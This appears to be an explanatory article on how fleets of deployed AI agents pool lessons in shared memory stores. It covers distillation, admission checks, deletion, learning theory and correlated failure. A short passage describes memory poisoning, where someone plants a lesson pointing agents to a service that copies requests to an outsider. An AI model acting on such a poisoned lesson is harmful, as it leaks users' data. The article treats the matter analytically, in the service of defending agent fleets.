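# Pooled experience across fleets of deployed AI agents

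## How a fleet of agents pools what it learns

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, calling other software, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Companies usually run more than one copy of an agent. Thousands may run at once, each for a different user or on a different machine, and many of them run into the same obstacles. Pooled experience means that the copies record what they learn in a shared place and read from it, so that what one copy has worked out, the others don't have to work out again.

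An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, serving one user, task or machine. The *shared store*, or *pool*, is the collection of records, lessons and skills that instances write to and read from. A *fleet* consists of all the instances that read from the same shared store. A coding agent and a code reviewer are therefore in the same fleet if they read the same notes. Two companies that license the same agent but don't share notes run separate fleets.

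### Why an agent forgets

By default, the model behind a chatbot does not learn from the people who use it, though daily users tend to assume it does. Its weights, the numbers fixed during training, stay the same however often it runs, which is why Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Real-World*, describe language models as static and stateless. An agent keeps what it knows about its current task in its context window, the limited stretch of text that the model takes in at each step. That text is lost when the session ends, which *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's guide to its hosted Claude agents, describes as the default. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, borrows Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what happened before.

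A bigger context window would only delay the loss. Even a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) fills up, as Osmani points out, and the model's work gets worse well before that. A window of any size also holds context for only one instance.

Suppose a company keeps its invoices in an internal service. The documentation lists the service's port, the number a program needs to connect to it, as 8080, but the operations team changed it to 8443 last month without updating the documentation. An employee in sales asks an agent for the unpaid invoices. The instance tries 8080 twice without success, searches the configuration files, finds 8443 and delivers the list. After the session closes, the next instance that needs an invoice starts with 8080 again. This example is invented, but *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that merges many users'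 sessions into shared skills, reports an agent that dealt with a wrong port by trial and error until the right setting was added to a written procedure.

### Six steps from one instance to the next

The port number reaches other instances in six steps: act, record, distil, admit, store and deliver. The first step needs nothing new, because the instance discovered the port number while doing its job for the employee in sales.

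While the instance works, the software around the model records a *trajectory*, which contains the request, the agent's actions, the responses and the outcome. The actions and responses matter most. Ma and colleagues keep every tool call and error message, because a wrong argument or a missing check seldom shows in the final answer. In this example, the final answer is a list of invoices, and only the trajectory includes the refused connections and the configuration file that resolved the problem.

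Distilling turns the trajectory into a *lesson*, a short piece of reusable guidance such as "The invoice service listens on 8443, not 8080; see line 12 of its deployment file." The instance can write the lesson itself right away. GitHub (2026) gives its coding assistant, Copilot, a tool for this, and each entry holds a subject, a fact, the lines of code that support the fact and a reason for remembering it. Alternatively, an *evolver*, a model or program that reads many trajectories, can write or edit the shared guidance later. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job, lasting minutes to a few hours, in which a model reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions, merges duplicates and replaces stale entries. An evolver has evidence that no single instance has. If twenty instances independently found that the service listens on 8443, they probably were not all looking at a test copy of it,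 as a single instance might have been.

The evolver may also produce a *skill*, a longer written procedure that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into a main instruction document, supporting resources such as scripts or templates, and conditions for when to apply it. The port would be one line in a skill for closing the month's accounts.

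Distilling deliberately discards most of the record. *Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that notes on particular episodes are 5 to 20 times smaller than the raw trace, skills 50 to 500 times smaller, and general rules at least 1,000 times smaller. By its estimate, a thousand episodes that take up 500,000 tokens as notes would take up about 5,000 as skills and 500 as rules. An instruction such as "use port 8443" easily survives distilling, but the conditions it depends on, such as "in the European data centre, since the March move", may not. A general rule, such as "check the deployment file before trusting a documented port", will still apply after the next move, but it doesn't give the port number.

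*Admission* is the decision to let a contribution into the shared store, including any checks made first. Anthropic attaches memory stores with read and write access unless the developer chooses otherwise, so an instance's note enters the store without any check when the instance saves the file. GitHub restricts who can contribute. Facts about a code repository can come only from the actions of users with write access to it. SkillClaw tests the old and new versions of a skill overnight on the previous day's tasks and keeps the better one.

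A stricter test shows what rigour would cost. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, place it at the receiving end: each participant tries the offered lessons one at a time on its own held-out tasks, and accepts a lesson only if the measured gain in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 2e, where

e = √( [(m + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)] / 2n ).

Here m is the number of lessons offered, n is the number of test tasks and η is the risk of error that the participant will tolerate. The rule guarantees, with probability at least 1 − η, that the participant ends up no worse off than it would be without the pool. With ten lessons, 200 test tasks and a tolerance of 5 percent, e is about 0.16, so a lesson must raise the success rate by some 33 percentage points to pass. With 2,000 tasks, it must raise the rate by 10 points. A correct lesson about the port of one service,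 which matters in perhaps one task in a hundred, would fail in both cases. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend filtering or batching the items first. For small facts, a citation is a far easier check, since the next instance can open the deployment file and look.

Once in the store, the entry needs an address and should have *provenance*, a record of the contributors, trajectories and edits it came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that traces each memory to an agent and a session. Stores also differ in how long they keep entries. Copilot's repository memories expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), so a port number that nobody has confirmed lately would eventually be removed.

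The last step is to deliver the lesson to other instances. When an employee in accounts asks for an invoice the next day, a second instance reads the entry and connects to port 8443 on the first attempt. Its trajectory also goes into the record and may later count as evidence for the lesson.

### Trajectories, lessons and weights

The port was shared as a written lesson. Fleets can also pool raw trajectories or changes to the model's weights. The choice determines how fast experience spreads, whether a person can read it, and how it can be removed.

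Agents can share raw trajectories soonest because nobody has to process them. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) placed a small model's own earlier attempts in its context as it worked through 109 tasks in four environments. Mean success rose from 28.8 to 49.4 percent without training. The experiment tested one agent learning from itself, not a fleet, but it shows how much a model can gain from raw records. A person can read a trajectory, but hardly the thousands that a busy fleet produces in a day. Trajectories also include whatever the user's files contained, so Yang and colleagues keep them with their owners and share only what the owners distil from them. An operator can remove a trajectory by deleting the record, but the lessons already drawn from it remain.

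Written lessons and skills spread immediately where an instance writes straight to the store, and overnight where they are tested first. They are the easiest to inspect, because anyone who can read English can see that the entry gives the wrong port and correct it. Removing a lesson completely is harder, because its content can survive in other entries. If the service moves again and someone deletes the note about port 8443, the skill for closing the accounts still contains that number. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) isolates this problem by deleting source records and testing whether a model can recover their content from summaries made before the deletion. Where the store has a complete record of each summary's sources, a wider deletion can retire every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuild it from the remaining records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes deletion as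 a cascade through logs, summaries, cached prompts, shared memories and skills. It adds that systems that summarise loosely have already lost the links needed to trace this cascade.

Changes to weights take the longest to make. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, updates its Composer model. The company collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result against the previous version and releases it. One round takes about five hours. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that extracts lessons as text from trajectories on the users' side, then trains them into the model on the server. Experience stored in the weights uses no context and needs no lookup, but it is bulky to send.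 Yang and colleagues cite about 76 megabytes a round for a small add-on set of weights, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 megabytes a run for edits to skills.

A fact stored in a model's weights, such as the one about port 8443, can't be looked up as a line of text. Training is also a poor way to teach such a fact, because the training signal is noisy and takes large batches to show progress, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Training suits habits, such as when to ask the user a question. To undo a bad habit, the vendor can return to an earlier saved version and lose everything the model has learned since, or retrain without the data that caused it. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard but computationally prohibitive for modern language models. Other methods need less computation and try to erase selected material from a trained model, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026),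 a survey of them, judges current solutions immature.

### What "instant" means

Whether a discovery benefits the whole fleet instantly, as vendors and researchers often say, depends on how it is delivered. With *retrieval*, an instance looks up an entry when it needs one, while *synchronisation* sends the new version to every instance, whatever that instance is working on.

Under retrieval, "instant" means that the next lookup can find the lesson. An Anthropic store appears to each instance as a folder of files. What one session writes syncs to the others that share the folder, so an instance halfway through a task can open the file and find 8443. Copilot loads recent memories when a session starts, so a session already under way doesn't get the new lesson. Lessons spread unevenly in both designs. An instance that never works on invoices never sees the lesson, and one that searches for "billing"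 may miss it. A wrong entry does damage each time an instance looks it up. Deleting it prevents further lookups, but an instance that has already read it keeps it in context until the session ends.

With synchronisation, all the waiting happens before the release, and only the changeover is instant. In Cursor's case, no instance has the improvement for five hours, and then the new version goes live for all of Composer's users on that service. If the new version is faulty, every instance gets the fault at the same time, and fixing it takes another release.

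Many systems combine the two. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reads a project's instruction file at the start of every session, so a line about the invoice port would take up room even in sessions unrelated to invoices. A skill can be stored on every machine but enter an agent's context only when the task needs it.

### How far a lesson travels

The smallest common pool covers one code repository. GitHub (2026) lets all of a repository's contributors see facts about it, but shows personal preferences only to their owner, so those preferences are not pooled. A team can share an instruction file through the version control system that already distributes its code, or attach its own store. For a whole company, Anthropic suggests a store that instances can read but not write to, alongside stores for individual users that instances can both read and write to.

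When companies pool what their agents learn, the obstacles are as much legal as technical. Yang and colleagues imagine banks whose agents verify customers' identities. The banks cannot exchange records, but they could exchange a rule that locks an account for 30 minutes after three failed one-time codes. The widest pool draws on all of a vendor's customers, as Composer's training does, and makers of robots and vehicles can pool experience at the same scale.

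Sharing a pool more widely brings in more contributors and readers, but less of what it contains is true for all of them. For example, a note to use port 8443 can be right throughout one company but wrong at another, where the payroll system may use that port.

*Negative transfer* is a loss of performance caused by guidance that was right where one instance learned it but wrong where another uses it. It can happen without anyone intending it, whereas *poisoning* is deliberate. Someone contributes data or experience to put a harmful lesson in the shared store, such as the port of a service that copies every request to an outsider. Both kinds of bad lesson spread through the same loop as useful ones, and just as fast. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents with past experience in context made fewer lookups, which is the saving that pooling promises, but also often skipped inspecting and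 verifying the task in front of them. An instance that trusts the store saves time by not checking, even when the store is wrong. How much faster does a fleet learn by pooling, how much more likely are its instances to fail together, and which checks reduce that danger without losing the speed?

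## Theory: how much faster a connected group learns

Pooling helps most with failures that are rare for one instance but common across the fleet. If 1,000 instances each do 20 tasks a day and a failure occurs in one task in 10,000, a single instance will have that failure about once every 500 days. The fleet does 20,000 tasks a day, so the failure will occur about twice a day.

Suppose that an instance learns the remedy by failing once. If the instances learn separately, each has to fail for itself, which makes about 1,000 failures in all. If the first to fail writes a lesson that reaches the others within a day, the fleet has about three failures: the one that taught the lesson and two more while the lesson is on its way. In general, a fleet of M instances that each do k tasks a day, with a failure probability of p per task and a delivery delay of d days, has about

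1 + Mkpd

failures with a pool and M without one, provided that the delay is short.

The 1,000 failures would take years to build up, though, and few companies run the same agent on the same systems for that long. Over the first 30 days, instances with no memory would have 60 failures, separate learners about 58, and the pooled fleet still about three. Private memory barely helps with a rare failure over that period, because hardly any instance encounters it twice in a month.

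A bigger fleet gains more from pooling, up to a limit. With 10,000 instances, 20 would fail before the lesson reached them. The ratio of failures without a pool to failures with one can never exceed 1/(kpd), which is 500 in this example, and only faster delivery can raise that limit.

### What breaks the estimate

The estimate assumes that all 1,000 instances face the same obstacle. Suppose instead that they are split evenly among 20 departments, each with its own billing system that needs its own remedy. Each department then encounters its version of the failure about once every ten days, and the fleet has about 22 failures before it has learned all 20 remedies. If every instance needed its own remedy, pooling experience would not reduce the number of failures.

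Lessons that don't transfer raise the total even more. If the remedy works for 900 instances but not for the other 100, those 100 have to find their own, and the total rises from three to about 103, even if the useless lesson does them no harm. Whether the lesson takes an hour or a day to arrive hardly matters by comparison.

One failure may also show only that something is wrong, so the instances still have to find a remedy. Suppose there are ten plausible remedies and ten instances run into the problem at the same time. If each tries a different remedy, the fleet learns which one works after a single round of attempts. But if all ten reason alike and start with the same guess, the fleet learns no more from that round than it would from one attempt.

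### What shared observations buy

Statisticians study this kind of learning with the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs, and it learns about an option only by choosing it. Its *regret* is how much less it earned than it would have by choosing the best option every time.

When agents share all their observations, they split the cost of exploring. According to *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2025), the regret of a whole group over T rounds must grow at least in proportion to the sum of log T/Δᵢ over the inferior options, where Δᵢ is the amount by which option i falls short of the best. No amount of sharing gets the group below that. But M agents can divide the sum among themselves, so that the average regret of each is of the order of

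(1/M) Σ (log T/Δᵢ) + C,

where C depends on the options and not on the number of agents. The part of regret that grows with time is therefore M times smaller than for a lone learner, and with enough agents little more than the constant is left.

Most work that agents do is harder than picking from a list, because a choice made now affects which choices are open later. *Reinforcement learning* deals with such sequences of choices. In *concurrent* reinforcement learning, many agents learn in the same environment at once and share their data. The guarantees are weaker than for picking from a list. In *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025), the worst-case bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of agents, so the bound per agent shrinks by the same factor. With 1,000 agents, it is about 32 times smaller than with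 one. The method also keeps only the latest round of trajectories to save storage, which loosens its regret bound by a factor equal to the square root of the number of rounds.

Delay also hurts performance in these models. *Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022) considers agents that all follow one policy until the next central update. Early on, a poor policy affects every agent at once, and the guarantee on regret worsens by a factor of the square root of the number of agents, though this penalty disappears in the long run.

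### Why copies have to explore differently

Sharing data can make agents explore in the same way. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) argue that a group explores efficiently only if its agents adapt to new data as it arrives, stick to a plan long enough to learn from it, and divide the possibilities among themselves.

Their example of why agents need to split up has ten parallel corridors, each with an unknown reward at its far end. An agent picks a corridor at the start and can't switch. Under a standard "optimistic" rule, an agent goes wherever the best plausible reward is highest. This is sensible for a single agent, since it either collects a good reward or learns that the reward is poor. But agents with the same data calculate the same answer, so all of them enter the most uncertain corridor and ignore the other nine until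 enough of them have reported back. In the simulations, 100,000 agents following this rule did only as well, per agent, as 100 agents that spread out.

Random choice solves that problem but can create another. In a second test, agents start in the middle of a chain of 100 points. One end holds a large reward and the other a large penalty, and the agents don't know which is which. If each agent makes a new random guess at every step, it keeps changing direction, and even a very large group runs out of time before any agent reaches an end.

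Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution, *seed sampling*, gives each agent a random number that it keeps throughout. The agent combines this seed with the group's latest data to form its own model of the environment, then acts as if that model were correct. Agents explore in different directions because their seeds differ, and each explores consistently because its seed stays fixed, even as new data changes its model. In a harder search for the best ten-step path through a random network, the optimistic rule led to 49.9 percent more regret than seed sampling, and guessing afresh at each step led to 191 percent more. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) later adapted the method to problems of practical size.

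Copies of a language model that read the same store resemble the optimistic agents more than the seeded ones. They choose their words with some randomness, but nothing assigns one copy to try the second-best remedy and stick with it for a whole task. The fleet's operator would have to arrange that, and the user whose task serves as the experiment might well object.

### The case against full connection

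In the results so far, more sharing is always better as long as the agents explore sensibly, but research on organisations and science has found conditions under which it is worse. James March, in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), simulated an organisation whose members learn from a common code of beliefs, which closely resembles a shared store. The code in turn learns from members who are right more often than it is. Organisations ended up knowing more when their members adopted the code slowly, because dissenting beliefs survived long enough for the code to pick up the good ones.

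David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a similar result in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Their simulated agents copied a neighbour with a better solution or, if no neighbour had one, tried a small change to their own. Well-connected groups were ahead at first, but poorly connected groups finished with better solutions because they had not all copied the same early success.

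The philosopher Kevin Zollman shows in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, first published in 2007, how the harm can arise even when everyone reasons correctly from honest data. Four medical researchers can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck each of them gets a result that has a probability of 0.6 if the treatment is worse and 0.4 if it is better.

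If all four share their results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so nobody uses the new treatment again and the group gets no further evidence about it. The group has a 16 percent chance of permanently abandoning the better treatment in this way. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56, so she would have run another trial and perhaps corrected the mistake.

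A group that wrongly drops the new option stops collecting the data that would expose the error, whereas a group that wrongly favours it keeps using it and eventually learns from the results. For a fleet, this makes a lesson such as "the new export tool is unreliable, use the old one" riskier than its opposite, because if the lesson is wrong, the instances that follow it never find out.

Zollman then ran 10,000 simulations for each of several networks. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled fastest and were most often wrong. Groups arranged in a ring, where each agent saw only two neighbours' results, were slowest and most reliable. Across all possible networks of three to six agents, groups succeeded less often as the share of possible links in use rose. Later writers call this the *Zollman effect*. In 2010, Zollman found it again with agents that held more detailed beliefs.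 The 2010 work also showed that stubborn agents can protect a group as missing links do, by maintaining several opinions for a while.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that the ring was more reliable than the fully connected group only where learning was hard. Zollman's two options are hard to tell apart because they succeed 50 and 50.1 percent of the time. With ten agents each making 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. Among 100 agents comparing Zollman's original options, the ring was right 100 percent of the time and the fully connected group 99.12 percent, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the connected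 group 20. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), a separate set of simulations, produced only isolated cases of a wrong consensus, all in fully connected networks working on harder problems.

For common tasks, then, this effect poses little risk to a large fleet, and sharing experience can save it a great deal of time. The risk depends on how many instances have tried each option, so it is greater for rare problems. A fleet of 1,000 that meets a failure only twice a day may write its lesson after the first observation. Rosenstock and colleagues found the effect to be strongest with small samples like this.

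They prefer to leave the links in place and have agents either keep testing the option that looks worse or wait for more evidence before settling. When they reran related simulations with eight agents, the ring did better than the fully connected group if agents tried the apparently worse option 5 percent of the time, but the fully connected group did better at 35 percent. Continued testing also explains why bandit theorists reach the opposite conclusion from Zollman. The agents in *Distributed Thompson sampling under constrained communication* (2024) choose partly at random and so never stop exploring, and the bound on their average regret is lower in better-connected networks. Zollman's agents always take the option they currently think best, as an agent working for a customer has every reason to do.

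Experiments with people are fewer, and their results conflict. In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (2008), Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone had connected players guess numbers to find the highest score on a hidden curve. Fully connected groups did best when the curve had a single peak, but less connected groups did better on harder curves, where a good guess could lead everyone to a lesser peak. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd used a computer task that rewarded cumulative invention, and partly connected groups developed complex solutions that fully connected groups never reached. The paper attributes the difference to copying, since members of the fully connected groups imitated whoever was ahead and lost the variety of ideas they needed to combine. But in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*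 (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported that well-connected groups did better even on a search problem of the kind thought to favour sparsely connected ones. The players in all three experiments differed from one another more than copies of one model do.

### Copies that merge what they learn

Some writers on AI expect pooling to do far more than reduce repeated failures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that people can pass on knowledge only by slow teaching, whereas thousands of identical digital agents can train on different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Kalvapalle (2024) reported for the University of Toronto that Hinton later said this ability to share probably makes digital intelligence the better form, and that this was what had worried him.

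The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that if copies of an AI could learn on the job and merge what they learned, one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy, and might become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. An earlier Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a company run by a central model that sends out specialised copies and absorbs everything they have seen. Patel was only 25 percent sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

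The argument depends on each copy learning from its own work. The models above assume this, since their agents update correctly after every trial, so they aren't evidence for it. Patel himself thought in 2025 that AI systems lacked this ability. He compares written lessons to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next a page of notes. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in a reply, preserved with a copy of the essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). In his view, reinforcement learning could come to resemble human learning on the job, and the gap is one of degree, because current systems judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. He added that if learning efficiently from few examples takes a lot of computing power, superintelligence might not follow quickly. Cursor's retraining of Composer is already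 a coarse form of learning from work.

Copies must also pass on what they learn efficiently and without losing much of it. Identical copies that train together can do this by averaging their weight changes, which is the case Hinton describes. Written summaries lose more: Patel reports that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. The theoretical models again assume that this condition holds, since their agents see one another's results exactly.

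The models do support the claim that many learners' experience adds up, provided they face the same problem. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that seed sampling was designed for agents in identical environments, but jobs differ from one another. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A model could learn to do this for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, but Patel doubts that a training process for every such task would be worth building. He thinks people underrate how much of most jobs consists of knowledge like this. If he is right, much of what one copy learns would be of little use to the others.

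The advantage would also have to be decisive, and none of the models shows that it would be. They compare groups of learners with single learners, not one company's fleet with another's. Their gains also level off, at the constant C in the bandit bound and at the limit set by delivery time in the worked example. Patel expects progress on learning from experience to come in steps that rival laboratories soon copy, so he does not expect the first laboratory to get there to gain a runaway lead.

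## Theory and experiment: why systems that share knowledge fail together

Pooling reduces how often a fleet fails, but it can also make the remaining failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 instances each have a 1 percent chance of failing at a task. If they fail independently, about 10 will fail, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the chance of 30 or more failures is below one in a million. Now suppose all 1,000 follow one shared lesson, that the lesson has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and that it alone decides the outcome. Then there is a 1 percent chance that all of them fail, and otherwise none do. The mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is just under 100.

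Most fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. If each of N instances fails with probability p and the outcomes of any two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√( Np(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ).

If each of 1,000 instances has a 1% chance of failing, a correlation of only 0.1 between their failures raises the standard deviation of the number of failures from 3 to 32, while the average stays at 10. The wider spread matters a great deal to a company whose staff can redo 10 failed invoices by hand but not 1,000, though not to one whose losses are proportional to the number of failures.

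A *common-mode failure* is the failure of several supposedly separate systems from one shared cause. Installing spares, the usual remedy for unreliable parts, does not prevent it. If three computers vote and each is independently wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, but if all three run the same faulty program on the same input, the majority is wrong as often as a single computer. One copy of a program does sometimes keep working when another fails, because many faults appear only in particular internal states. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite a fault-tolerant system from the computer maker Tandem in which two copies of the same software ran loosely in step and survived 82 percent of software failures. Instances of an agent also differ in their tasks and contexts, but a lesson that every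 instance reads makes those contexts more alike.

### Why independent work produces the same mistakes

*Design diversity* means building redundant systems differently so that they are less likely to fail on the same input. In software, its best-known form is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Early reliability estimates were based on the assumption that versions written separately would fail independently.

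Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally don't, even if the teams never communicate. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. A program picked at random then fails on x with probability θ(x), and its average failure rate over the inputs that arise in use is E[θ]. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

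P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The first term is the answer that independence would give. The second is never negative, and it disappears only if every input is equally hard. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

The fleets in the opening example are the two extremes of this formula. If θ is 0.01 for every task, the variance is zero and a given pair fails together once in 10,000 tasks. If θ is 1 for one task in a hundred and 0 for the rest, the variance is 0.0099 and the pair fails together once in 100. Littlewood and colleagues give a small hypothetical example in which versions fail on 0.58 percent of inputs and two of them fail together on 0.37 percent, about 110 times as often as independence predicts.

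Adding more versions still helps in many cases, but less than expected. With one plausible distribution of hard inputs, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a system would need 17 versions to reach the reliability that five would give if they failed independently. If more than half of the possible programs fail on an input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. An evolver that trusts a lesson because most instances reported it runs the same risk on any problem that misleads most of them.

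The result changes if the versions come from different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, so that a program from method A and one from method B fail together with probability

E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose programs from method A fail 2 percent of the time on half of the inputs and never on the other half, while programs from method B do the reverse. Each method has a failure rate of 1 percent, but a program from A and a program from B never fail together, whereas programs that failed independently sometimes would.

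Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. But even if the covariance is positive, mixing equally reliable methods should help when the system needs only one working version. With five versions and three methods, dividing the versions two, two and one among the methods is better than three, one and one. There is no such rule for systems that decide by majority vote, and mixing methods can do harm there.

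### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1984, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986, gives their full results. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

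Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from both universities shared failures, so shared classes can't explain them.

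The main objections came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and thought a six-page specification left too little room for diversity. They also pointed to a later UCLA study in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

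Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance tests, and that their failure rates were lower than in any UCLA experiment with published rates. They said UCLA's 64-page specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the later UCLA study had not tested for independence. A NASA study whose team included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and also rejected it.

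The reply settles the argument about independence better than the argument about scale, because all the programs were short. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and they did not conclude that diversity is useless. On average, a single program failed 0.07 percent of the time and a system of three voting programs failed 0.004 percent of the time, though Littlewood and colleagues note that some of these trios were less reliable than some single programs.

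In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents. Five agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 programs to the original specification in three programming languages. As in the original experiment, there was substantial common-mode failure.

### Monoculture, from operating systems to language models

Dan Geer and colleagues applied this reasoning to whole markets in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They argued that because most computers ran Microsoft's operating system, an attacker who found one flaw could disable a large share of them at once. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update caused widespread failures without an attacker. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a monoculture can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model, each of two employers does better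 by using the more accurate of two ways to rank applicants, but if both use the same ranking, the overall quality of their hires can fall.

Buying from different vendors helps only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, so diversity may well fall as models improve. The team also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers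 had judged independently.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts any model that doesn't know the answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that corrects for this effect. The correction helps explain why models agree, but an operator whose instances all choose the tempting option still has a common-mode failure.

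Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk to a whole group. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2 percent represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

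The closest measurement for a fleet that runs one model is from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. On any one question, the random variations in a model's repeated answers were uncorrelated, as Eckhardt and Lee assumed. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, because the model tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation for two answers from different models was 0.591.

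The effective number of independent answers among N is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between the answers. At a correlation of 0.906, the answers from either 30 or 1,000 copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. Without shared error, it would have fallen by at least 74 percent.

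### What a shared store adds

If copies of a model already make the same mistakes, a shared store adds little risk from mistakes that come from the model. It adds more risk from mistakes that come from what an instance has read or experienced. Eckhardt and Lee's argument provides a way to separate these two kinds of mistake.

Let θ(x, s) be the probability that an instance fails on task x when its notes say s. If each of two instances keeps its own notes, and the notes vary independently, both fail on x with probability (Eₛ[θ])², where Eₛ is the average over the notes an instance might have. If they read the same notes, the probability is Eₛ[θ²]. The shared store therefore adds

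Eₓ[ Varₛ(θ) ],

the variance that comes from the notes, averaged over tasks.

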